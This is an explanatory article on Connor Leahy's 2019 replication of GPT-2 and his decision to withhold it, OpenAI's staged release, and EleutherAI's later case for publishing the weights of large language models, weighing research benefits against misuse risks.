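# Connor Leahy's GPT-2 replication and EleutherAI's case for releasing large language models

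## Background: GPT-2, its staged release and the founding of EleutherAI

In February 2019 the San Francisco research organisation OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that produces text), but at first declined to publish it in full because it feared misuse. The decision started a long argument about which parts of an AI system researchers should make public. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, joined the argument in June 2019, when he announced a copy of GPT-2, promised to publish it and then changed his mind. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained its own large language models and let anyone download them.

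### Language models and what their makers can publish

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that might come next. The model calculates these probabilities using its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. To write, a computer picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, software compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next word more probable. The parameters' values at the end of training are the model's weights.

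Researchers often grade such models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N words it is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual word in position i. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI reported that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test in which guessing a word requires keeping track of a long passage. The previous record was 99, and OpenAI estimated that human readers would score roughly 1 to 2.

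The developer of a model can publish a paper, the code, the training data, the weights, or some combination of these. A paper describes a design that works, so a group with enough skill and money can attempt a replication, which means training a new model from the description to match the original's performance. The training code saves the group much of the engineering. The data saves it the work of collection and lets outsiders check what the model learned from. Even with the paper, code and data, the group must still pay for the computation.

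Publishing the weights removes that cost. Anyone who has them can run the model, study its internal workings and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. The developer can't recall the weights once strangers have copied them. With API access, outsiders send requests to the owner's servers and never hold the weights, so the owner can watch how they use the model and cut them off.

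In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated the cost of reproducing GPT-2's weights from its paper. He reasoned that the earlier GPT had taken eight graphics processors (GPUs) a month to train and that GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters. Renting eighty GPUs for a month would cost around $50,000, and trial and error might double the bill. He assumed that OpenAI's code was available, but the company had withheld its training code, so the true cost for an outsider was probably somewhat higher.

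### OpenAI's decision and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which the company had collected by following links that Reddit users had rated well. The model could write coherently for a page or more, but its quality was erratic. About half of its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, and it could do badly on technical ones.

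OpenAI said people might use such a model maliciously to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, or automate spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model, but published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of GPT-2.

OpenAI presented this as an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It hoped to prompt a discussion of publication norms, the shared expectations among researchers about what to publish, when, and after what checks. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work and release it themselves, but said that withholding the model would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field more time for discussion. OpenAI was claiming only to delay wider access, but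 much of the press coverage treated the model as too dangerous ever to release.

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no timetable beyond a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. In an update that May, it set out its plan for a staged release, in which it would gradually publish larger and larger versions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which surveys release methods, explains that the intervals are meant to leave time to watch malicious users and study possible harms. The schedule below follows OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), except for the last date, which comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

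| Date in 2019 | Model released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters (first labelled 117M) | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million (first labelled 345M) | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million (called 762M in May) | First version of the report, a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

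OpenAI later explained that its original parameter counts had been wrong. Some writing from the period uses the older labels, "117M" and "345M", for the models relabelled "124M" and "355M".

Between releases, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger models, some under a legal agreement and others through a secure interface. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest, and it treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts and obtained consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's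 best detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to reach at least 99.9 per cent.

Two of those three results gave grounds for more caution, so the case for the November release depended heavily on the fourth finding, that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues report that staff monitored public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. The staff found talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and it had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could not reveal what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing. The finding is decent evidence about amateurs, but it offers very little evidence about the actors OpenAI considered most likely to have the means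 and the motive.

Events outside the company had also weakened the case for waiting. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students in Munich and at Brown University had written publicly about their copies. By November, other organisations had released larger models. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" could no longer work, since motivated people could reproduce the results. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give later developers a completed example of a staged release. Synced reported that within an hour of the final step, the engineer Adam King had put the full model on a website where anyone could try it.

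### The dispute of 2019

Academic language researchers were mostly hostile to the February announcement, and some suspected that OpenAI was seeking publicity. EFF, the American digital-rights organisation, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised how it had done so. The fullest statements of the two positions were a pair of essays in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI.

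Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of The Gradient, argued for publication in the magazine's article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict the first kind, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows about it. Stalin's retouched photographs worked on viewers who did not know that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop, which almost everyone knows about, has done little harm. Zhang thought that GPT-2's text was too incoherent for direct misuse, and that secrecy would fail anyway because others would replicate any discovery within years, if not months. Meanwhile, researchers would be unable to check and build on the work. He would accept a short delay if OpenAI committed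 to a date. Howard added that a foreign power planning to disrupt an election could find $100,000, but that the small organisations that might build defences could not and would have to go without.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that the comparison with Photoshop fails because people tell one another about the world mainly in words and use pictures as support. He worried less about long fake articles than about astroturfing, the faking of public support. Organisers of fake comments to the US telecommunications regulator had given themselves away by reusing formats; with a model like GPT-2 they could have produced endless short, varied comments at almost no cost. A public that learned to distrust all such text would have to give up something, perhaps anonymity or open forums. Zelikman conceded that a copy would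 probably be online within a few months and that the richest abusers could build their own. He still thought withholding the model was worthwhile, because it gave lawmakers some time to respond and let the field practise on a fairly low-stakes case. He would have allowed non-profit institutions to use the model under contract.

The two writers made nearly the same forecast about replication, but they disagreed about how much a few months mattered and whether people learn to resist a deceptive technology by living with it or by preparing for it.

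Both camps drew on computer security, where a researcher who discovers a flaw in a program is expected to help those affected prepare before publishing the details. An attack that comes without such warning is called a "zero-day". OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure" and pointed to the long debates in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Howard, though arguing for release, accepted part of the comparison and was reluctant to endorse a norm under which zero-day threats were acceptable in AI. But the custom in security is only to delay the details, which are eventually published. Howard also believed that the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to give many people the same tools. He remained undecided, because release would bring malicious use sooner but secrecy would leave fewer defences. An important difference from security is that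 a software company can use the delay to repair the flaw, whereas nobody had a comparable repair for readers who believe what they read, or a detector good enough to substitute for one.

### EleutherAI and its models

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a successor with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI offered access through an API but did not release the weights. That summer a few enthusiasts on a Discord chat server began to discuss building a copy. Leahy still had access to many TPUs, Google's specialised chips for machine learning, through a Google research programme that had supported his GPT-2 project. According to EleutherAI's (2021) history of its first year, the group opened its own server on 7 July 2020 under the name LibreAI and soon renamed itself EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI names Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as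 its founders.

The group started with data, because OpenAI had neither released GPT-3's training text nor described it in much detail. At the end of 2020 it published the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text. It then used its TPUs to train two models named GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The members regarded these as practice for something much bigger and left them on a hard drive for months. They released the weights on 21 March 2021 and were surprised by the public interest.

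GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June 2021. Training took about five weeks on Google's chips, according to InfoQ (2021), and the model roughly matched OpenAI's published results for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. EleutherAI released the weights, the code, a notebook for running the model and a public demonstration. Jack Clark, who had co-written OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, wrote in Import AI's *The scaling will continue until performance saturates* (2021) that he did not agree with all of EleutherAI's arguments for release, which centred on safety research, but was glad that it had written them down. He was more puzzled that Google was supplying computing power for these replications without explaining why.

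EleutherAI trained its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, on GPUs from the cloud company CoreWeave. In January 2021, CoreWeave had agreed to provide hardware for a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, it asked for public thanks, a smaller and cheaper version of the model, and open weights. EleutherAI (2022) announced the model in early February 2022 and released the weights on 9 February, after a week's delay as a courtesy to its donors. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, described it as the largest model of its type with public weights, to the best of their knowledge. On the LAMBADA benchmark, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of the missing words, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-J-6B and 75 per cent for DaVinci, the strongest GPT-3 model in the comparison.

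EleutherAI never released a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. An early EleutherAI project page set the goal of reaching that size and beyond, but the largest model it mentions, with 200 billion parameters, had run for only one training step. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the work with CoreWeave, and everyone involved was a volunteer with other commitments. EleutherAI wrote that by the end of 2022, the largest freely available model equalled GPT-3 in size and GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen to a three-way tie for sixth place. The group no longer saw a need to compete on scale and turned to studying how models work. By then, Leahy and Black had left to run Conjecture, an AI safety company that launched in March 2022.

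## The 2019 case: how Leahy copied GPT-2 and why he withheld it

Leahy built his copy of GPT-2 in April and May 2019, mostly alone in a university computer lab, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model under its staged release. Leahy (2019) estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the project took about 200 hours and cost him €600–800. He had taught himself machine learning in his free time and had never worked with Google's TPU chips or with a Transformer, the type of neural network GPT-2 uses.

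### Building the copy

OpenAI had published the code that defines GPT-2's structure. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation based on interviews with AI researchers, reports Leahy's view that this code was "basically 80% of what you need". Leahy still had to collect the text and write the software that fed it to the model and trained the model. For the text, he took a ready-made list of links from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, OpenAI's own threshold, then downloaded the pages and extracted the words. In the notes to his code, *GPT2*, he put the cost of collecting the text at about €500, which would be most of what he spent.

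Leahy trained the model on computing power from Google, through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that lends TPUs to researchers free of charge. The first chips he received had too little memory for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and he had more or less given up when the programme's staff wrote to ask for feedback. He mentioned that he was trying to make GPT-2 and would need a full "pod", a large group of linked TPUs, and they gave him one. The final training run took about a week, with interruptions, on a v3-512 pod, which Leahy described as more powerful than OpenAI's machine. Google's sponsorship covered an expense that would normally have slowed an outsider down. Leahy valued the computing at around $43,000, close to Howard's estimate of $50,000 for reproducing the weights.

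Leahy guessed that someone at Google found the project funny. Aaron Gokaslan, a Brown University student who later copied GPT-2 with help from the same programme, offered a commercial explanation, which Shevlane finds more convincing. Developers have to write a large model's code for particular chips, so if the published GPT-2 copies ran on TPUs, people who wanted to build on them would find it easier to rent TPUs from Google than to rewrite the code for Nvidia's GPUs.

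Without OpenAI's full training code or data, Leahy had to guess at several settings. He listed the differences he knew of. One was the optimiser, the rule for turning a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Leahy believed OpenAI had used Adam, which stores two running averages for every parameter. He could not fit these into a TPU's memory alongside so large a model, so he used Adafactor, which keeps a compressed summary instead. He extracted text with the program Newspaper, whereas OpenAI had combined Newspaper with another, Dragnet, and his links were more recent. He also biased the sampling towards long texts, so that 70 per cent of the time the model trained only on texts of at least 512 tokens (words or fragments of words). He was unsure how OpenAI had set the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters, and how it had used dropout, which switches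 off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation.

### How good the copy was

Leahy announced the model on 6 June as a replication of the full GPT-2. A week later, after OpenAI helped him evaluate it, he published much worse results in his *Addendum* (2019). The first two rows below give his figures. The other two come from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2. All the figures are perplexities, so lower is better.

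| Model | WikiText2 | LAMBADA | PTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 18.67 | 8.63 | 36.51 |
| Leahy's copy, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |
| Smallest GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 29.41 | 35.13 | 65.85 |
| Best result before GPT-2 | 39.14 | 99.8 | 46.54 |

WikiText2 consists of Wikipedia articles, and PTB, the Penn Treebank, mainly of newspaper text. On LAMBADA, which requires keeping track of a long passage, the copy's perplexity was about 12.7 times GPT-2's. GPT-2 typically gave the right word a probability of about 11.6 per cent (1/8.63), and the copy about 0.9 per cent.

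The copy also did worse on all three tests than the smallest GPT-2, which has about a twelfth as many parameters and had been public since February. It even did worse than the best models before GPT-2. Radford and colleagues reported slightly different scores for the full GPT-2 (18.34 on WikiText2, for instance) from those in the addendum, but the differences are far too small to affect the comparison.

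Leahy had missed the gap through what he called rookie mistakes. He had let his training and test data mix, and a model can score well on text it has already seen. He had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. The samples he posted came from a version of the model saved about halfway through training, so they did not show what the final version could do. He had also not taken the time to test the model properly. With as much hardware as OpenAI and code as close to the paper as he could make it, he assumed the result would match.

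Why the copy fell short is still unclear. In the addendum, Leahy wrote that he believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix. In the notes to his code, which he updated after deciding against release, he wrote that he did not know the cause and had not found a bug that would explain it. Rowan Zellers, lead author on Grover, a language model built to study machine-written fake news, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right. Zellers thought that Leahy had used too little data and had probably left out some important optimisation settings, but no experiment separated the possible causes. The choice of text extractor was probably not the cause, because *OpenGPT-2* also extracted its text with Newspaper alone and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets.

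Zellers had shared Leahy's first announcement as evidence against the staged release, arguing that even an undergraduate could reproduce GPT-2. That conclusion was premature in June, because the model Leahy had produced with free hardware and OpenAI's own model code was weaker than the one OpenAI had already released.

### From a deadline to a reversal

None of this was known when Leahy published *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker* on 6 June, alongside his technical post. He promised to release the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He set out his reasons for releasing them in about 11,000 words and asked readers to attack them. He argued that a model like GPT-2 might push people to deal better with misinformation. He thought automatic detectors would not remove the need for trust, since people would be trusting a machine instead of their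 own judgement.

Leahy had other motives. He told Shevlane that he had believed OpenAI was a large organisation hoarding information out of greed, and that the mystery around GPT-2 had made copying it more attractive. He thought most people who responded to the post favoured release.

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and two researchers who had worked on GPT-2, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, citing Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy had a better opinion of OpenAI and was somewhat more worried about the model, but he was still inclined to release it.

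Leahy changed his mind after a second call, with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies how to build a superintelligent AI safely. Leahy admired MIRI's work. Shlegeris conceded that releasing the model would probably do little direct harm, but he was concerned about the much more powerful systems that would come later, and how researchers would by then have learned to treat colleagues who wanted to be careful. Leahy agreed completely. On 13 June he announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not publish the model.

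Some readers thought Leahy should not have opened with a public deadline. They thought a cooperative person would have written to OpenAI privately and gone public only if no answer came within a few days. Shlegeris has since confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy without the public post, so a private approach would probably have missed the argument that persuaded him. But Leahy could not have known that in advance, and since OpenAI replied within a day, writing privately first would have delayed him very little. The critics' advice is therefore better for anyone in the same position. The harm in this case was small, because Leahy had left more than three weeks for objections and took them seriously.

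A less charitable explanation is that Leahy reversed his decision to save face. He had announced a historic copy and then learned that it did not work, while prominent people in the field were treating him with respect. A principled essay about restraint was a more dignified ending than releasing a failure. Leahy answered that learning of the failure had made him more inclined to release the model, because most of the safety concerns were gone and he felt he might as well publish the weights and apologise. He also disclosed the model's weakness at the top of the essay. His call with OpenAI is better evidence than his own account of his motives, since an hour of friendly attention from the most prestigious people involved had not changed his decision. Respect probably made him more willing to listen, particularly to someone from MIRI, but it does not explain why that conversation changed his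 mind when the OpenAI call had not.

### The norm argument

Shlegeris's case, with what Leahy added to it, comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. At some point a developer will build an AI system that is dangerous to release.
2. That developer will need time to check the system, and is less likely to take it if other researchers mock the delay or use it to get ahead.
3. A custom of respecting such delays forms slowly, so researchers have to practise it on systems that may well be harmless.
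4. The staged release of GPT-2 was an early attempt to establish the custom, and publishing a copy against OpenAI's wishes would weaken it.
5. Withholding this copy costs little.

Leahy should therefore withhold the copy, even if releasing it would do no direct harm.

This argument is appealing because people can accept it even if they disagree about how dangerous GPT-2 was. Some OpenAI staff had reasoned similarly. An employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron said that publication norms had to start changing "now, when it will seem like a big joke", or researchers would not be ready to change them in five years, when it would matter.

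The claim that one student's copy could weaken the custom is harder to support. Several companies did defer to OpenAI in 2019. Hugging Face, then developing a conversational AI, promised in May not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule although it thought the risk of fake news was overstated, and Nvidia withheld the weights of Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion parameters. But these companies had their own reasons, including courtesy and fear of bad publicity. Shevlane argues that companies can maintain such a custom because their managers can block publication, whereas universities have little such power over their researchers. An undergraduate who withheld his model could do little to change either situation. Leahy's fear of becoming the famous first case of defiance was reasonable, given how much attention his post had received,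 but he may have overestimated how many people would follow his example.

Zellers would have disagreed about the harm of withholding a model. He told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers who cannot study a model cannot prepare defences against a hostile one. His team had tried a compromise with Grover in May, publishing the smaller models and the training code and sending the largest model to researchers who asked by email. His objection would have been strong if Leahy's copy of GPT-2 had worked, but it was very weak because researchers could already download a better model from OpenAI.

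The custom could also go wrong in ways that the argument leaves out. A company might call its model dangerous to keep a lead over its rivals, which is roughly what Leahy had first suspected of OpenAI. Honest warnings may come too early, and after enough of them researchers would learn to ignore the next one. Clark later acknowledged the timing problem in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He compared it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but is still unlikely to get the date right.

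These are good reasons to keep any delay short, and Leahy was defending only a delay. He wanted researchers who were unsure about a model to be able to take time without being ridiculed. His argument gave him a reason not to publish before OpenAI did, but that reason no longer applied once OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

Leahy's supporters praised him for escaping the unilateralist's curse, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two co-authors. The curse is that when many people can each take an irreversible step alone, the one who most underrates its harm tends to take it. Suppose ten groups each have a harmful model and an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

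Leahy published his reasons, waited and read the replies, which is what one person can do to catch such an error. But if one of the ten groups drops out, the chance of publication falls only to about 61 per cent. Restraint has a large effect only when most of the groups share it, so the curse is a better argument for a norm than for any single decision to withhold. The argument also assumes that publication would be harmful, and if OpenAI had overrated the danger, deferring to it only delayed something useful.

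### What withholding the copy achieved

Critics called the decision symbolic, and Leahy agreed that it mostly was. He described it as a signal of good faith. He expected somebody to eventually succeed where he had failed, and he wanted cooperation to be the default before then. His one practical claim, in the *Addendum*, was a suggestion that the weights might be a "shortcut", because someone could start from them and use less computing power to train a better model. This is possible in principle, but nobody tested it, and the saving could not have exceeded the price of a full training run, which Gokaslan thought a patient developer could complete for under $10,000.

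Leahy withheld only the model that had made the news. He had already released a smaller one called PrettyBig, which was slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 that OpenAI had published at the time, and he left it online after his reversal.

Others soon released a model similar to the one Leahy had withheld. On 20 August OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size GPT-2. Two days later, Gokaslan and his fellow student Vanya Cohen put OpenGPT-2 online, with 1.5 billion parameters. Shevlane reports that its perplexities were generally slightly worse than those of the largest GPT-2 and better than those of the second largest. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had done the work by adapting Grover's code. They argued that many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for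 detecting machine-written text. They estimated that one training run cost about $50,000, but the students had used about $500,000 of free computing from Google on ten runs, of which the first was the best.

Google thus kept sponsoring copies after Leahy's case, though the attention he received had made it more careful about publicity. According to Gokaslan, the programme's staff asked only that the students release theirs quietly, because they did not want headlines about Google giving away "dangerous compute".

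The Brown students had not discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy team. They had emailed GPT-2's authors with technical questions but received no reply, whereas Leahy had a call within a day of his public deadline. Solaiman and colleagues later admitted that OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got, and recommended better channels between organisations. It is unclear whether a conversation would have changed the students' minds. They had considered the staged release and rejected its premise that GPT-2 was hard to copy.

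In September, researchers at the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Users could specify the kind of text they wanted, including posts in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Critics of OpenAI's caution had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to propagandists. The Salesforce team consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other groups, but did not contact OpenAI's policy team. It justified the release by saying that other scientists should be able to reproduce the work and that defenders needed the tools. It also asked users not to promote violence or hatred, but acknowledged that the request was not legally binding.

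If Leahy's copy had worked and he had published it on 1 July, a full-size GPT-2 would have been available about seven weeks before OpenGPT-2. Withholding it could therefore have given the staged release at most those seven weeks, and because the copy was so weak, it gained almost no time. Cameron conceded to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 in November, although OpenAI had publicly emphasized completing its original plan.

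## The 2021 argument: EleutherAI's three reasons for release

By early 2021 Leahy was again copying an OpenAI model, and this time he and his colleagues meant to publish the result. He told VentureBeat that models like GPT-3 were part of an inevitable fall in the price of convincing digital content. He thought the most useful thing EleutherAI could do was get these models to academics and others with few resources. A few months later he set out the group's case in a short essay, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* He wrote that EleutherAI considered AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important, and was "quite certain" that building and releasing a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm.

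### The three reasons

Written out as premises and conclusions, EleutherAI's reasons are:

1. **Research.** Some important safety research requires the weights of large models. This is above all true of interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. GPT-3 already exists and has caused no catastrophe, so models of that size are not catastrophically dangerous. Researchers should therefore have the weights now, before models become dangerous.
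2. **Copying.** More than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed how simple such a model is to build. The most dangerous 1 per cent of actors probably cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, and they can build their own. Withholding the weights therefore prevents almost nothing.
3. **Obscurity.** The real weakness lies in how society handles information, and language models are only the latest tool for exploiting it. Limiting access to them is security through obscurity and leaves the weakness in place. People should therefore study the attacks and develop defences.

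The obscurity argument's claim that restriction cannot work depends on the copying argument. If withholding the weights does stop a fair number of people who would do harm, both arguments become much weaker, and the case for release depends on the research argument.

### What safety research needed

EleutherAI was right that interpretability researchers need the weights. These researchers record the numbers inside a model as it processes text, change some of them and see how the output changes. An API normally returns only the output. In a 2022 podcast from the Open Source Initiative, Leahy added that training a large model is very expensive but experiments on a finished one are orders of magnitude cheaper, so EleutherAI could pay for training once on behalf of many researchers. However, a spammer or propagandist would save just as much, and Leahy did not say why the saving would help researchers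 more.

EleutherAI also argued that size matters because some abilities appear only in larger models. Its example was few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Some safety researchers had asked Leahy why GPT-2 was not enough, and which three experiments he would run on a bigger model. He recalled in a 2022 interview that he could have named three, but that people would learn most from building the models and staring at them very hard. This fairly describes exploratory science, but it supports training a model more than publishing it. Leahy said that what he learned at EleutherAI was essential to setting up his next company, Conjecture, but he would have learned most of it even if the group had not released the weights.

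The claim that GPT-3 had proved safe rests on a year of supervised use, all of it through OpenAI's API. That is weak evidence about what people would do with weights on their own computers, where they could fine-tune the model for fraud and nobody could stop them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a paper from the think tank CFG, points out that changing a released model to behave in ways its developer did not intend takes little expertise or money.

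But EleutherAI had claimed only that models of this scale were not "world-endingly dangerous". A model that showed no sign of escaping human control on OpenAI's servers was unlikely to do so on someone else's, and GPT-J had only about 3% of GPT-3's parameters. The inference is therefore fairly sound for the risk of an AI takeover, but not for spam, fraud and propaganda, the dangers OpenAI had named in 2019.

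EleutherAI could also have shared the weights only with selected researchers, as OpenAI and the team behind Grover did with their largest models in 2019. Under such an arrangement, the developer vets applicants, sets conditions and can refuse access. It also needs people to do the vetting, and it may turn away critics or applicants without a university post. Leahy, as an undergraduate working alone in 2019, might well have been refused. A single leak would also make the weights available to everyone.

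For a model as weak as GPT-J, these drawbacks were probably a good enough reason to publish. With a more dangerous model, the research argument would justify only controlled access. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) argues that only an open-weight model can truly be the user's property, whereas a company sets the terms for using its API. That argument does require full release, but EleutherAI's essay did not use it.

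### Who could build their own model

EleutherAI offered no calculation for either of its 99 per cent figures. To support the first, it adapted a saying about the atomic bomb, that the only secret was that it was possible. It also cited an OpenAI estimate that the company led replications by about six months at best, and listed six other large models, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM, Google's Switch Transformer and Huawei's PanGu-α. This is good evidence that rich companies and governments could copy GPT-3.

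EleutherAI then went further, arguing that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, "just about anyone can". But the volunteers had not built one, and they never built a model as large as GPT-3. According to VentureBeat, they had concluded that training one that size would take at least two years, even with Google's generous supply of chips. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that when EleutherAI started, only a few dozen people really knew how to make these models, all of them at large corporations. His own failed copy of GPT-2 also suggests that not just anyone could build one.

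The second figure matters more because it concerns who would gain from a release. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse would cause 100 units of harm a year if everyone had the weights. Let *s* be the share of this harm that comes from actors who could train their own model, and let *f* be the fraction of their harm they would cause even without a release. If everyone else could do harm only if given the weights, release adds 100 × (1 − *sf*) units a year.

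| Share from actors able to train a model (*s*) | Fraction they would cause anyway (*f*) | Harm without release | Harm added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 99 | 1 |
| 60% | 100% | 60 | 40 |
| 99% | 80% | 79.2 | 20.8 |

Under the first row's assumptions, EleutherAI is right, and withholding the weights is nearly pointless. In the second row, release increases the harm by two-thirds. The third row keeps EleutherAI's 99 per cent but assumes that some actors who could train a model wouldn't bother. For example, a government that could afford to spend millions of dollars on a propaganda model might have better uses for the money, but still use a model it could download for free.

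EleutherAI supported its figure by saying that damage from such technologies is probably heavy-tailed, with a few actors causing most of it. Even if that is true, those actors might not be the ones with supercomputers. A skilled gang of fraudsters could do far more damage than most criminals and still be unable to train a large model. The argument is most convincing for the Russian government, Leahy's usual example.

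The share is also likely to fall as models improve, because a more capable model gives more help to people with few skills of their own. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* gives a rough estimate that releasing models that significantly help amateurs would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. It also suggests that open weights speed up safety research and make society more aware of AI, which could reduce the larger risk of AI taking control. The estimate is one person's guess about systems far more capable than GPT-J, but the two views together show that someone can accept EleutherAI's research argument and still reject its copying argument for later models.

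The research argument would also be weaker if just about anyone could build such a model, because universities could then build their own and EleutherAI's release would add little. The obvious reply is that academics lack the computing power. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, EleutherAI's executive director Stella Biderman noted that no American academic institution had ever trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more.

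The reply is good, but many people who might misuse a model also lack the computing power to train one. The two arguments work together only if the people who cannot train a model include many useful researchers and few who would do serious harm. That may well have been true of GPT-J in 2021, but EleutherAI gave no evidence for it, even though most of its case depends on it.

### Obscurity and "Photoshop for text"

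Security through obscurity usually means relying on attackers not to find out how a system works. OpenAI had published a description of how GPT-3 worked but withheld the trained model, so it was restricting access more than hiding the design. Withholding the model is useful for as long as training another one is expensive.

EleutherAI was right that delaying a model's release does not fix society's vulnerability to manipulation. But OpenAI had claimed in 2019 only that a delay would provide more time, and researchers with access can work on defences during that time. Release is better for defence only if the additional researchers who gain access achieve more than the additional attackers, and EleutherAI assumed that they would.

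The essay also accused large companies of "security theatre". It argued that they give up little by putting a model behind a paid API, and can then claim to have contributed to safety while troll farms and social media algorithms do more damage. The suspicion was reasonable, since OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 and had licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft, but restricting access can prevent some abuse even when it is profitable.

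EleutherAI called language models "Photoshop for text" and wrote that nobody had dealt with faked images by banning Photoshop. Zhang had used the same comparison in 2019, and Zelikman's objection to it applied here too. Leahy made a more practical argument to VentureBeat, that anyone who wanted to spread extremist views would find it cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm than to use a language model. That was plausible for the models of early 2021, but it could not stay true for long if the price of convincing digital content was falling, as he said in the same interview.

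### Why the 2019 argument did not stop the release

In 2019 Leahy had withheld his copy of GPT-2 because he thought researchers needed to practise respecting one another's caution before a truly dangerous system arrived. None of EleutherAI's three reasons addresses this. The copying and obscurity arguments are about direct harm, and Shlegeris had already conceded that releasing the GPT-2 copy would probably do little harm. The research argument comes closest, because it is about what people lose when a model is withheld. Withholding GPT-J, a working model that was useful to people who could not get GPT-3's weights, would have been a greater loss than withholding a broken copy of GPT-2 that was of little use to anyone.

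EleutherAI could have given a better reply, that a custom of respecting a colleague's delay does not oblige anyone to respect a company's permanent control of a product. In 2019 OpenAI had asked for time and promised to review its decision, so deferring to it meant waiting a few months. OpenAI made no such promise about GPT-3's weights. The essay hints at this argument when it complains about commercial APIs, but it does not mention the 2019 decision or explain why the earlier reasoning no longer applied.

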